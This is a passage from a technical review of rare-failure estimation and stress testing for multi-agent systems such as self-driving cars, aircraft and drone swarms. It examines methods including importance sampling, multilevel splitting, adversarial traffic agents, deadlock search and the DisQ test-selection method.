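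It did better with the camera policy, where learning took only 20,000 runs. With 50,000 further runs at the strictest threshold, its standard error was 1.8 per 100,000, compared with 4.6 for plain sampling. However, its estimate was lower than the plain one at all four thresholds. At 0.24 seconds, it gave 19 dangerous runs per 100,000 and plain sampling gave 43, a gap of about 2.5 standard errors. The gap may be due to chance, but degenerate weights would also make the estimate too low.

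The family of distributions can also be too simple. O'Kelly and colleagues' sampler draws the cars' starting positions and speeds independently. If a car can be boxed in from the left or from the right, such a sampler may produce mostly one kind of failure and represent the other with only a few runs that have very large weights. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) extends the cross-entropy method to sequential decisions, which better suits disturbances that depend on earlier events in the run.

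### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting reaches a rare failure through a chain of less rare events and needs no weights. Let $c(x)$ measure how safe a run is, for example by the smallest distance between any two aircraft. The tester sets a series of falling thresholds $\epsilon_0 > \epsilon_1 > \dots > \epsilon_K$, where every run passes the first and only failures pass the last. Then

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \prod_{k=1}^{K} P\bigl(c(x) < \epsilon_k \mid c(x) < \epsilon_{k-1}\bigr).$$

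In the version Corso and colleagues describe, the algorithm starts with ordinary runs and keeps those above a danger threshold, say the most dangerous tenth. It copies these until it has the original number again and makes small random changes to the copies. The changes have to preserve the natural probabilities among runs above the threshold. The algorithm then keeps the most dangerous tenth of the new set and repeats the process until the runs it keeps are failures.

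A failure with a probability of one in a million takes six such levels. If the runs at each level were independent, a 10% standard error would take about 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total, compared with 100 million for plain sampling. The real number is higher because copies of the same run resemble each other. All the final failures may descend from a few of the original runs, and the sample would then miss other kinds of failure.

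Studies of collision risk in dense air traffic use a version in which each copy, called a particle, is a snapshot of the whole simulated airspace. When a particle comes close to a collision, it is copied again, and each copy continues with new random disturbances. Bakker (2006) developed a method of this kind for free flight, a proposal for crews to keep their aircraft apart without relying on controllers. The demonstration had eight aircraft and tested the operation as a whole, so none was just a background agent.

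Bakker describes plain Monte Carlo simulation as infeasible because the state space is huge, and doesn't present it as a baseline for a speed-up. But the number of states doesn't affect how many plain runs a tester needs, so the obstacle is that collisions are so rare. *Rare Collision Risk Estimation of Autonomous Vehicles with Multi-Agent Situation Awareness* (2024) applies a particle method to road vehicles.

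Splitting is useful when many copies of the system under test fly together because the tester doesn't have to alter any agent's policy. But the simulator must save and restore its state, and the runs must contain enough randomness for copies of the same run to diverge. The measure $c$ must also reflect danger early enough. In the failure with three aircraft, all three receive conflicting messages before they get unusually close. A measure based on distance would not favor those runs when the messages arrive, so the algorithm could discard them before the aircraft get close.

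### Altering one vehicle at a time

In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) proposed importance sampling for the few decisions that matter and plain Monte Carlo for the rest. They argued that this suits traffic because most crashes involve few vehicles. In the United States in 2018, crashes with only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal crash injuries.

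In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained a neural network to make the alterations. At each step, a criticality measure estimates which background vehicle could most easily cause a crash within about a second, and by which manoeuvre. The network then sets the probability of that manoeuvre. The other background vehicles drive naturally, and so does the chosen vehicle when it doesn't make the manoeuvre.

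Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at this kind of task because crashes were too rare in the training data. Dense reinforcement learning removes the steps at which no manoeuvre would noticeably change the risk of a crash, and connects the remaining steps directly. In a related task, a network controlled the eight nearest vehicles and tried to cause as many crashes as possible. The dense method removed 99.3% of the steps and learned to cause crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress.

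To estimate crash rates, the network should be trained to minimize an average penalty rather than to cause as many crashes as possible. A run without a crash has no penalty. The penalty for a crash is its weight under the distribution that the network is learning, multiplied by its weight under the distribution that generated the training data. The average penalty measures how much the final estimate will vary, so reducing it makes the estimate more precise.

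The training runs also have to come from a separate, fixed policy. When the network learned from its own runs, crashes became more frequent during training, but the estimated crash rate was too low because training did not penalize the network for failing to cause the crashes it missed.

The baseline is the same test with all background vehicles driving naturally. The table shows how many tests each approach needed for a 90% confidence interval of ±30%.

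| Test | Natural traffic | Altered traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car on a highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car on an urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

Each experiment tested one vehicle. In the simulations, a driving model controlled it, and on the tracks it was a Lincoln MKZ running the open-source driving system Autoware among virtual traffic.

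The speed-ups from simulation are more informative than those from the tracks. For the 400-metre test, Feng, Sun and colleagues simulated about 234 million natural runs, and the crash rate matched the one from the accelerated tests. On the tracks, they used simpler traffic models because the original ones would still have required around 10,000 laps. The largest speed-ups, and the crash rates behind them, therefore come from simplified traffic. The 25 million baseline tests were also too many to drive on a track.

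Even in the simulations, uneven weights reduced the gain considerably. The altered traffic raised the share of 400-metre tests that ended in a crash about 20,000-fold, from 1.6 in ten million to 3.2 in a thousand. If all the crashes had carried equal weight, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, a tenth of the number needed. The speed-ups also leave out training, which ran on 500 processor cores. However, a tester can reuse the trained traffic for several systems, since testing a second driving model with it was about 1,000 times faster than with natural traffic and required no retraining.

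Faster simulators have since made the baseline easier to run. If each 400-metre test has ten vehicles and about 130 steps, the 190 million natural tests amount to about $2.5 \times 10^{11}$ agent-steps. At the million agent-steps per second reported for GPUDrive, they would take about three days on one machine, though this assumes simplified motion and excludes the time needed to run the policies.

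### Failures that sparse alteration can miss

Altering one vehicle at a time helps little with failures that require several vehicles to do something unusual together. When the network in the crash-causing task controlled eight vehicles, it found a crash in which one vehicle cut in ahead of the car under test, another changed lanes behind it and a third accelerated, surrounding the car. Suppose each of these manoeuvres has a natural probability of 0.001 and they must coincide. Raising one of these probabilities to 0.5 still leaves a joint probability of one in two million, so 91,000 tests would probably not produce the crash.

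The estimate remains correct on average, because the unaltered vehicles can still make these manoeuvres by chance. But most test campaigns would miss the crash and slightly underestimate the total rate, while an occasional campaign would find it and overestimate the rate. The confidence interval can't account for failures missing from the sample. One such crash adds little risk if the manoeuvres are independent, but a crowd has many possible combinations of manoeuvres, and a common cause can make any of them much more likely.

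Crash statistics are not enough to determine how many vehicles a tester should alter, because they count the vehicles in a crash and can leave out one that caused it. In another crash that Feng, Sun and colleagues found, the car under test hit one vehicle after swerving to avoid another that had cut in. The 91.5% figure also comes from human traffic, so it gives no information about many copies of one learned policy.

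The criticality measure can miss failures too. It covers only about the next second, so it may not flag a corrupted map or a lost message that causes a collision a minute later. In their 2021 study, Feng, Yan and colleagues used stand-in models of the car under test to judge which manoeuvres were dangerous, because the car's real policy is usually unknown. Failures caused by a weakness in the real policy that the stand-ins don't share appear in testing only at about their natural rate. A shared outage is easier to handle than thirty separate faults, because altering one disturbance adds one factor to the weight instead of thirty.

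### What the traffic model determines

Like the rule of three, all of these methods depend on a model of how the background agents behave. If the model is wrong, more runs only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong failure rate.

The datasets behind these models are large but cover limited conditions. Feng, Yan and colleagues used about 186 million data points from highway driving in Michigan, all in daylight on dry roads, with about 14,000 lane changes. They set the probability of each manoeuvre in each situation to its frequency in the data. A manoeuvre that never appears in the data for some situation therefore gets a probability of zero, and a crash that depends on it can't occur in the simulation.

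Over about 20,000 simulated kilometres, the model's distributions of speeds and gaps between vehicles closely matched the recorded ones. But human drivers in the United States crash only about once every 800,000 kilometres, so a simulation of this length mostly covers ordinary driving and hardly tests the behaviour that leads to crashes.

O'Kelly and colleagues trained their background drivers to imitate recorded highway traffic, which they note doesn't show how people react to self-driving cars. As they argue, the method can still find dangerous situations efficiently if the traffic model is wrong, but its probability estimates are only as good as the model.

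When the background agents are learned policies, every update changes $p$ and the old estimate no longer applies. Testers can sometimes reuse old runs by weighting each one by its probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. This works only for small updates. If 30 cars over 100 steps go from braking hard with probability 0.001 to 0.002, 100,000 old runs are only as informative as about 5,000 new ones. Language-model agents make a choice for every token, so ten agents that write 200 tokens in each of 20 rounds make 40,000 choices per run, and even a slight update can make the weights useless. Reuse fails completely if the policies are deterministic and the new one acts differently, because the old runs have zero probability under the new policy.

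Updating the system under test also requires new runs, but the tester can reuse the altered traffic. If every possible failure of the new version has some chance of occurring in that traffic, the estimate is still correct on average, though it may be less precise. Corso and colleagues describe a related approach that uses earlier, less safe versions of a learned system. These versions fail more often and in similar ways, so a classifier can learn from them which disturbances are dangerous and direct the sampling for the current version.

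## Stress tests with many copies of the system at once

The accelerated driving tests by Feng, Sun and colleagues had only one vehicle under test. When a test includes many copies of a system, the solver can place a few hostile agents among them or change the conditions they all face. Researchers have tried these approaches in simulations of aircraft, cars and drones.

### Thirty aircraft and a few adversaries

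*Safety Validation for Deep Reinforcement Learning Based Aircraft Separation Assurance* (Guo, Brittain and Wei, 2023) extends adaptive stress testing to traffic with many copies of the system under test, a learned policy that advises speed changes to keep aircraft apart. In each run, 30 aircraft fly through a simulated sector with two routes that cross once. They enter four to six minutes apart, so they are not all in the air at once. The solver controls one, two or five of them as adversaries, and the rest fly copies of the policy. An aircraft fails if it comes into conflict with another, meaning that they get too close.

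Every 12 seconds, an adversary slows down, holds its speed or accelerates. It receives a reward of 1 if its closest neighbour is less than 3 nautical miles away, a smaller reward if it is within 10 miles, and nothing beyond that. Unlike in single-system adaptive stress testing, the reward doesn't depend on how likely the adversary's actions are, so the method is a form of falsification and doesn't look for the most likely failure.

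If each adversary has three actions, five adversaries have $3^5 = 243$ joint actions at every step, and 30 would have about $2 \times 10^{14}$. A single solver controlling them all would have to choose among these joint actions. Guo and colleagues instead give every adversary the same neural network, which chooses one of three actions for one aircraft and learns from the pooled experience of all the adversaries. The joint space stays the same size, but the search covers only the part that one shared rule can produce. Two adversaries could still split roles, with one blocking a copy of the system while the other chases it, but each would have to determine its role from its own observations.

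Each adversary observes only itself and its five nearest neighbours, so the network's input would be the same size with 300 aircraft as with 30. An adversary can't take more distant aircraft into account, but the simulation still includes them, and a chain of reactions can reach them. Fixed routes also keep the action set small, because no aircraft can turn or climb.

There are 142,506 ways to choose five adversaries out of 30 aircraft. Guo and colleagues assign the roles at random in each training run, so one network learns to act from many positions in the traffic. If an adversary always flew in front of the same copy of the system, the network might learn only how to threaten an aircraft behind the adversary. The trained network can also run in additional aircraft without changes.

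Zhou makes a similar case for road traffic in *Aggressiveness-regulated Multi-agent Stress Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. Zhou reports that a single learning agent has trouble producing complex accidents as the number of traffic participants grows, and that several learning agents do better but need more computation. Zhou also limits how aggressively the agents may drive, to make the accidents more realistic.

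### Why learned search lost its advantage

Guo and colleagues compared the trained adversaries with adversaries that acted at random. Each figure below is the number of failed aircraft per run, averaged over 200 runs.

| Adversaries | All conflicts, learned | All conflicts, random | Adversary with copy, learned | Adversary with copy, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 1.20 | 1.84 | 1.03 |
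| 2 | 3.89 | 2.12 | 3.52 | 1.88 |
| 5 | 5.30 | 5.20 | 4.97 | 4.53 |

Learned search produced 68% more failed aircraft than random actions with one adversary and 83% more with two, but only 2% more with five. Guo and colleagues conclude that the learned adversaries did better in all three cases, but the margin with five is too small to support that. If the number of failed aircraft varies by two or three from run to run, the five-adversary difference of 0.10 aircraft is well within the sampling error.

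Five learned adversaries could have caused more failures than they did. An adversary leaves the run after its first conflict, so it can normally account for at most two failed aircraft, itself and a copy of the system. A single learned adversary came close to this limit, with 1.84 failed aircraft per run, but five reached only 4.97 out of a possible ten. The number of failed aircraft per adversary fell from 1.84 to 0.99 for learned adversaries, and only from 1.03 to 0.91 for random ones. Learned adversaries rarely conflicted with each other. Conflicts between two adversaries accounted for 0.16 failed aircraft per run, compared with 0.40 for random adversaries.

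A second experiment makes it even less likely that the traffic itself imposes a limit. Guo and colleagues cut one aircraft off from all information about the others, so it held its speed. With five adversaries, learned search then had a clear lead again, at 9.11 failed aircraft to 5.56.

That leaves the training as the most plausible cause. When five adversaries share a network that is still learning, each has to learn while the behaviour of the other four changes with every update. Training results can also vary by chance, and Guo and colleagues give one figure per setting without the spread between training runs. One check would be to run the network trained with one adversary in five aircraft. If it did much better than 5.30, the five-adversary training would be the cause.

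One adversary probably matters more to a tester than five. If each aircraft independently stops cooperating with probability 0.001, about 3% of runs have exactly one such aircraft, and about one run in seven billion has five. Five would be realistic if they had a common cause, such as a faulty update. With five adversaries, random actions would have found almost as many failures as learned ones in the test without lost communication, and random actions need no training.

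### Conflicts between two copies

A conflict between an adversary and a copy resembles an ordinary test with one system and a hostile neighbour. Testing for conflicts between two copies requires many copies. For example, if an adversary slows down, the copy behind it may have to slow down too, which brings that copy closer to the next one on the route.

The table shows how many aircraft failed per run because of conflicts between two copies of the system, first with learned adversaries and then with random ones. Each column is for a different number of aircraft cut off from information about the others.

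| Adversaries | None cut off | 1 cut off | 2 cut off | 5 cut off | 10 cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 / 0.17 | 0.12 / 0.18 | 0.27 / 0.11 | 0.23 / 0.24 | 0.14 / 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.34 / 0.21 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 0.42 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.15 | 0.14 / 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.17 / 0.27 | 0.27 / 0.19 | 0.47 / 0.20 | 0.25 / 0.19 | 0.24 / 0.09 |

These conflicts are rare, so most single comparisons in the table could be due to chance. A figure of 0.17 over 200 runs, for example, means 34 aircraft, or about 17 conflicts. With full communication, learned adversaries average 0.23 and random ones 0.22. Over the twelve settings with lost communication, learned adversaries average 0.25 and random ones 0.16, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance if the conflicts are independent.

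Guo and colleagues conclude that adversaries can force copies into unsafe actions, and that shared training taught the adversaries to cooperate. But the reward depends only on an adversary's distance to its own closest neighbour, so an adversary gets no reward for causing a conflict between two other aircraft, and conflicts between copies are a by-product. A solver rewarded for bringing copies close to each other might find many more of them. The tables also don't include results for copies flying without any adversary at normal speed limits, so some of these conflicts might have happened anyway.

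Conflicts between copies did not increase as more aircraft were cut off. Guo and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy still keeps copies apart to some degree, but the number of copies was also falling. With five adversaries, there are 25 copies and 300 pairs if no aircraft are cut off, but only 15 copies and 105 pairs if ten are.

A cut-off aircraft is dangerous even when it isn't hostile. One that just held its speed accounted for 0.78 to 1.04 failed aircraft per run in conflicts with copies of the system, about as many as one adversary taking random actions.

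In another experiment, all 30 aircraft were copies and the solver chose only their minimum speed. It used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and then tries the speed that might plausibly cause the most failures. The worst setting it found had 1.60 failed aircraft per run, compared with 1.00 for settings picked at random. When it could also change the maximum speed, the figures were 5.40 and 2.60. The limits apply to every aircraft, so the solver has only one or two numbers to choose, however many copies fly.

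These are the worst averages from each search, not failure rates in normal operation. They are all multiples of 0.2, which suggests that each comes from only a few runs. The highest of several noisy averages tends to be higher than its true value.

### Cars that all run the same software

Huai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software*, gave every car in a simulation the same driving system, Baidu Apollo. They mainly wanted to find collisions that developers can learn from. Scripted cars often cause collisions that the car under test couldn't have avoided. Huai and colleagues argue that if every car runs the same software and two of them collide, the software must have made a mistake.

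In this method, a genetic algorithm sets up each test but doesn't steer the cars. It chooses each car's route and starting time, the pedestrians and the timing of traffic lights, then repeatedly alters and recombines the best tests. It favours tests in which cars come close together, make many different decisions, have crossing routes or break rules. Because each car adds only a route and a starting time to the search, longer runs don't enlarge it.

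In 240 hours, the search found 165 runs with a violation. Huai and colleagues checked them by hand and attributed 123 to Apollo, which they sorted into eight types of bug. The other 42 were collisions in which a scripted pedestrian walked into a slow car. At the reported average of 47 seconds per test, 240 hours would allow about 18,000 tests, so roughly one in 150 revealed a fault in the software.

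For comparison, one Apollo car drove for 240 hours among scripted vehicles that kept a constant speed and ignored other traffic. This produced 1,109 collisions, none of them Apollo's fault. In 1,097 of them, a scripted vehicle hit the car from behind. A raw collision count can therefore be a poor measure of how safely the tested car drives. However, the scripted traffic was very crude, and vehicles modelled on recorded human driving, like those in the accelerated tests, would make a stronger baseline.

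One of the collisions depended on the actions of three cars. A car pulled into the opposite lane to pass a stopped car, met an oncoming car and stopped on the centre line to let it through. The oncoming car treated the first car as an obstacle, tried to drive around it and also got stuck on the line. The first car then began to return to its lane, but by then the car it had been passing was moving at 10 metres per second, and the two collided. A scripted oncoming car would have driven on, ending the sequence before the collision.

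Most of the problems the method found don't require a group of cars. A single car can roll through a stop sign, run a red light or fail to plan a route, and these account for 40 of the 123 cases. Huai and colleagues also state that two copies are enough to produce all eight types of bug. In this study, the copies mainly served as well-behaved traffic that made faults in one system easier to see.

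### Cars that wait for each other

A group of cars can fail even when each one drives cautiously. For example, two cars may each stop at a junction to let the other go first, and then neither moves again. This kind of deadlock requires cars that respond to one another, because a scripted car follows its path without waiting for other cars.

*STCLocker* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches for deadlocks among up to about six cars with the same driving system. It draws an arrow from one car to another if the first has stopped and its intended path overlaps with the second's predicted path at the same time. A closed loop of arrows counts as a deadlock. To produce more deadlocks, the program looks for routes that cross and adjusts the starting times so that the cars reach the crossing together. If one car would arrive six seconds before another, the early car starts three seconds later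 and the late one starts three seconds earlier, if possible. Before simulating new routes, the program also estimates how often they would cross.

The tests covered Roach, a driver trained by reinforcement learning, and OpenCDA, a system in which cars communicate and follow hand-written rules for cooperation. The table gives the average number of deadlocks over four road layouts, with two hours of search on each.

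| Driving system | Search method | Flagged by the program | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roach | Random | 7.6 | 5.4 |
| Roach | Doppelgänger | 6.2 | 5.0 |
| Roach | STCLocker | 65.4 | 46.4 |
| OpenCDA | Random | 38.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCDA | Doppelgänger | 52.6 | 29.2 |
| OpenCDA | STCLocker | 122.8 | 48.2 |

Cheng and colleagues emphasise the flagged totals, 188.2 for their method and 58.8 for the Doppelgänger search. Manual checks confirmed 94.6 for their method, only half of those flagged, and 34.2 for the Doppelgänger search. That is still a large gain, but most of it comes from Roach. On OpenCDA, their method found only about 1.7 times as many confirmed deadlocks as the Doppelgänger search.

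The manual check also undermines a comparison between the two driving systems. Cheng and colleagues describe Roach, the learned driver, as surprisingly better at cooperating, because their search flagged 65.4 deadlocks for it and 122.8 for OpenCDA. The confirmed figures are 46.4 for Roach and 48.2 for OpenCDA, so these results give little evidence that Roach deadlocks less often.

*Drivora* (Cheng, Briand and Zhou, 2026) presents a general platform for tests like these. The platform can run one driving system in any number of cars, and it includes 12 driving systems and five search methods. In a demonstration, the search found a deadlock among three cars with the same driving system. This shows that such a deadlock can occur in simulation, but not how often, because the paper leaves systematic experiments to future work. The platform also runs many tests in parallel, and the number completed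 in a given time grows almost in proportion to the number of simulators. This shortens a test campaign but doesn't reduce the computation each run needs.

Industry has not yet made deadlocks a priority. Practitioners interviewed for *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing self-driving cars, considered them less critical than collisions. They added that deadlocks may matter more once many self-driving vehicles share the roads.

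### From 5 to 15 drones

Yao, Dash and Pattabiraman (2026), in *Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms*, measured how the size of a swarm affects the results of a search for failures. They disturbed the position data of one drone and looked for runs in which another drone then collided or got stuck. The drones used two published control algorithms, Vicsek and Olfati-Saber, which are hand-designed rather than learned. No run had a collision without a disturbance.

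Each figure is the share of 100 missions in which the search found a failure.

| Search tool | Control algorithm | Disturbance | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster | Vicsek | Smaller | 21% | 36% | 54% |
| Faster | Vicsek | Larger | 49% | 59% | 74% |
| Slower | Vicsek | Smaller | 28% | 42% | 83% |
| Slower | Vicsek | Larger | 49% | 65% | 94% |
| Slower | Olfati-Saber | Smaller | 61% | 87% | 97% |
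| Slower | Olfati-Saber | Larger | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The rates rise with the number of drones in every row. Yao and colleagues attribute this to density, since all the swarms start within the same 50-metre range and larger ones are more crowded. The number of drones alone could explain much of the rise. With the Vicsek algorithm, every failure was a collision between a drone and the obstacle in its path. If each drone had the same independent chance of hitting the obstacle, the 21% rate for five drones would become 38% for ten and 51% for fifteen, close to the measured 36% and 54%. For the larger disturbance, the same calculation gives 74% and 87%, more than the faster tool found. Testing swarms of different sizes with equal spacing would help separate the two effects.

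Search time grew more slowly than the number of drone pairs to test. Each test involves an ordered pair, one drone that receives the disturbance and one that fails, so there are 20 possible pairs with 5 drones and 210 with 15. The faster tool needed an average of about 6 or 7 simulated missions to find a failure with 5 drones and about 13 with 15. At two minutes per mission, that is roughly 13 minutes and 26 minutes. The faster tool ranks the pairs by how strongly one drone influences the others, so it doesn't have to try them all. The slower tool tries every pair and needed 4.2 times as many missions on average.

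That shortcut did not work for the Olfati-Saber algorithm. The faster tool found no failures, while the slower one found them in 61% to 100% of missions. A tester with only the faster tool could have concluded that this algorithm was the safer of the two.

### Fixed routes, identical copies and simulator error

Fixed routes can make a test too harsh or too lenient. The aircraft in the study by Guo and colleagues can't turn or climb, so they remain in conflicts that a real crew might escape by turning. They also can't produce failures like the one in which three copies of ACAS X gave their aircraft the same climb rate. Yao and colleagues kept the obstacles in the same places in every mission, so their rates may not hold for other missions.

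When every vehicle is a copy, the test can't reveal behavior that is harmless among copies but dangerous to others. Suppose a driving policy never signals before it turns and ignores other cars' signals. Its copies might drive together without trouble, but human drivers would have no warning of its turns. Copies can also make deadlocks look more common than they would be in mixed traffic, because two cars that apply the same rule to the same situation may both wait, while a human driver would often go. Drivora's test format configures each car separately, so a tester could mix old and new versions of a policy.

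The simulations also leave out most perception errors. Guo and colleagues give each aircraft the exact state of the others, except when they deliberately cut off that information. In the Doppelgänger tests, a program passes each car's true position to all the other cars, and Cheng and colleagues take positions directly from the simulator. Huai and colleagues justify their focus on planning with an earlier study that found more bugs in planning than in perception and prediction combined. But leaving out perception errors removes an important source of common-cause failure. For example, a test without cameras can't reproduce collisions that happen when low sun blinds the cameras of every car heading west.

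Failures can be hard to reproduce. Apollo's modules don't always give the same output when a test runs again, and a small difference in one car can change what all the others do. In *DeFT* (2026), Huai, Chen and colleagues extract tests of the planning module from runs of the full system. These tests detected the same 658 collision failures every time and cut the time to reproduce failures by 44% to 78%. However, a test of one planner on its own doesn't include the reactions of the other cars.

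## Choosing which tests to run

At two minutes per simulated mission, one simulator can run about 720 drone-swarm missions a day. A program can generate far more starting states than that, so the tester has to choose among them. Test selection means using a quick measurement to predict which tests are likely to fail, then using the simulator time on those.

### Agents that expect different rewards

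Gross and colleagues propose a measurement for cooperating agents that receive one shared reward. Their agents learn by deep Q-learning, in which a neural network estimates a Q-value for each action, the expected total reward if the agent takes that action now and the best-looking actions afterwards. Since all agents receive the same reward, their estimates for the same situation should roughly agree. In the paper's example, one agent estimates a total of 100 for its best action while its partner, in the same state, estimates 20. At least one estimate must be wrong by 40 or more, and agents with such different estimates may choose actions that don't work well together.

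The method is called DisQ, short for "disagreeing Q-values". It adds up the differences between all pairs of agents:

$$D(s) = \sum_{i<j} \left| Q_i^{\max}(o_i) - Q_j^{\max}(o_j) \right|,$$

where $o_i$ is what agent $i$ observes in starting state $s$, and $Q_i^{\max}$ is its highest Q-value there. In the example, $D(s) = 80$. DisQ runs the test only if $D(s)$ exceeds a threshold $\lambda$. To set $\lambda$, the tester runs 25 ordinary tests and takes the value that 90% of their starting states fall below. About one candidate in ten should then pass the filter, although with so few calibration runs the share usually lay anywhere between 4% and 25%.

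Checking a candidate takes one evaluation of each agent's network and no simulation. Checking ten candidates to find one worth running takes a tenth as many network evaluations as a 100-step run.

Agents can also disagree for good reasons. An agent that sees a blocked path should expect a lower return than a partner that can't see it, even if both have learned perfectly. DisQ is also poorly suited to finding common-cause failures among copies that share a network, because the copies can all be wrong and still agree.

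### Where DisQ helped and where it did not

Gross and colleagues tested DisQ in four simple environments. In Simple Spread, two to six agents have to cover an equal number of landmarks without colliding. In Speaker Listener, one agent can only send messages, and the other has to move to the correct landmark. In Coin Collector, agents gather coins on a grid under time pressure. In Knight Wizard Zombies, a knight fights zombies while a wizard heals the knight. For each environment, the researchers trained one set of agents with a shared network and another with separate networks.

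They added DisQ to random sampling and to a genetic search that builds each new batch of starting positions from the two runs with the lowest rewards. The genetic search gives a candidate without a gap the worst possible score, so it does not build on that candidate. A run counts as a failure if its reward is among the lowest 5% of rewards under random sampling, so about 5% of randomly sampled runs fail by definition, or slightly more where many runs tie.

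Each cell gives the percentage of executed runs that failed, first with a shared network and then with separate networks.

| Environment | Agents | Random | Random + DisQ | Genetic | Genetic + DisQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Collector | 2 | 8.6 / 5.6 | 13.2 / 5.2 | 15.3 / 6.7 | 25.0 / 4.9 |
| Knight Wizard Zombies | 2 | 5.2 / 5.9 | 4.6 / 5.9 | 5.7 / 6.4 | 5.2 / 5.5 |
| Speaker Listener | 2 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 10.9 / 11.4 | 8.0 / 10.8 | 18.2 / 22.7 |
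| Simple Spread | 2 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 8.5 | 8.7 / 15.0 | 7.6 / 20.3 |
| Simple Spread | 3 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 3.4 / 8.4 | 20.7 / 13.0 | 5.9 / 11.7 |
| Simple Spread | 4 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 7.0 / 7.6 | 27.2 / 10.8 | 26.4 / 15.0 |
| Simple Spread | 5 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 6.8 / 6.6 | 19.2 / 16.3 | 22.0 / 14.3 |
| Simple Spread | 6 | 5.0 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 6.9 | 5.2 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 6.7 |

Adding DisQ to random sampling raised the failure rate in 12 of the 16 configurations, but adding it to genetic search did so in only 8. Gross and colleagues claim an improvement over both methods in most configurations, but these failure rates support that claim only for random sampling. Genetic search without DisQ had a higher failure rate than random sampling with DisQ in 12 configurations, so a tester who can use only genetic search or DisQ would usually do better with genetic search.

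The best result came from Speaker Listener with separate networks, where genetic search with DisQ found 1,008 failures in 4,444 runs. Random sampling needed 25,000 runs to find 1,250. Plain genetic search found 2,691 failures but ran all 25,000 candidates. DisQ therefore found fewer failures among a given number of candidates, but it needed less than half as many runs per failure as plain genetic search.

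DisQ performed worst on Simple Spread with three agents and a shared network, where it cut the rate at which genetic search found failures from 20.7% to 5.9%. It therefore excluded most of the starting states that had made the search effective.

With separate networks, the gain over random sampling in Simple Spread shrank as the group grew, from 8.5% with two agents to 6.9% with six. The formula may be part of the reason. If one agent disagrees with all the others, the disagreement appears in $n-1$ of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, a share of $2/n$. That share is a third with six agents and 2% with a hundred, so small differences among the remaining pairs could hide the disagreement. This study did not test DisQ on groups that large.

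The definition of failure matters too. In Simple Spread, when the agents shared a network, 22% of failing runs and 16% of passing runs included a collision. With separate networks, the figures were 48% and 22%. But passing runs were about 19 times as common as failing runs, so 90% to 93% of the runs with a collision counted as passes. A tester whose specification forbids collisions would have to record them directly, as Gross and colleagues suggest for safety-critical systems.

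### What DisQ needs

DisQ needs the agents' value estimates, which a developer has but an outside tester of a sealed product does not. It also needs a separate estimate from each agent. Deep Q-learning provides these, but some common training methods provide only action probabilities. Others use a single value network for the whole team, so the difference between agents is always zero.

The estimates also have to be good. With a shared network and two agents in Simple Spread, tests chosen by DisQ had a failure rate of 2.7% after 10 million training steps, which was lower than with random sampling, and 7.7% after 100 million, which was higher. For fully trained agents in the same environment, larger gaps were associated with lower rewards, so a tester could rank candidates by the size of the gap.

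Finally, some sign of the failure must be present at the start of the run. In Knight Wizard Zombies, where the agents' starting positions account for only 0.4% of the variation in reward (compared with 7% in Simple Spread with two agents), DisQ made no clear difference. In Simple Spread with separate networks, 59% of failing runs developed their first gap only after the start.

A tester could watch for such gaps during a run, but that would require running the simulation. The gaps would also be an unreliable signal. With separate networks, a gap appeared at some point in 82% of failing runs and 38% of passing ones. With a shared network, a gap appeared in about a quarter of each.

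### Searching for different failures

A filter can keep selecting the same failure in slightly different forms. Gross and colleagues didn't measure how varied the failures they found were. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) make variety an explicit goal in *Enhancing Multi-agent System Testing with Diversity-Guided Exploration and Adaptive Critical State Exploitation*. Their method, MASTest, looks for new behaviour by individual agents, such as a robot taking an unfamiliar route, and by the team, such as the same robots dividing their work in an unfamiliar way. It also alters agents' actions at critical moments to provoke failures.

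In a cooperative navigation task, the failures the method found were on average 30% to 104% farther apart than those found by the baseline methods, and they included 71% to 300% more distinct patterns. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the failures were 74% to 370% farther apart and included 50% to 500% more patterns. The number of patterns is probably more useful to a developer, because two failures can be far apart and still have the same cause.

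MASTest has to run a test before it can assess how new the behaviour is, so it can't skip uninformative tests. DisQ can, and it works with any source of candidates, so the two could be combined. Unlike DisQ, MASTest can change the agents' actions, so a failure it finds may depend on an action that the policy would not have chosen. The tester then has to decide whether such a deviation is plausible.

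*FairTest* (Wang and Xie, 2026) compares a predictor-based search with MASTest and three other methods, giving each the same number of runs. The goal is to find runs in which the reward is unevenly divided among the agents, such as a chase in which one of three pursuers lags far behind. The search favours runs that a trained predictor scores as unfair and runs in which the policy rated the available actions almost equally. It found 221% more of these failures on average than the best of the other methods. This is weak evidence about how well the methods find accidents, since MASTest was not designed to find unequal rewards. The search also simulates each altered candidate before ranking it, so the ranking improves later candidates but doesn't avoid simulating the one being ranked.

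### Predicting results for a new system

A surrogate model predicts the result of a test from its starting conditions. Gross and colleagues describe an earlier tool, Indago, that trains a surrogate on the successes and failures recorded while a single agent was learning. Training already produces these data, but they come from less capable versions of the policy and may not reflect how the finished policy fails.

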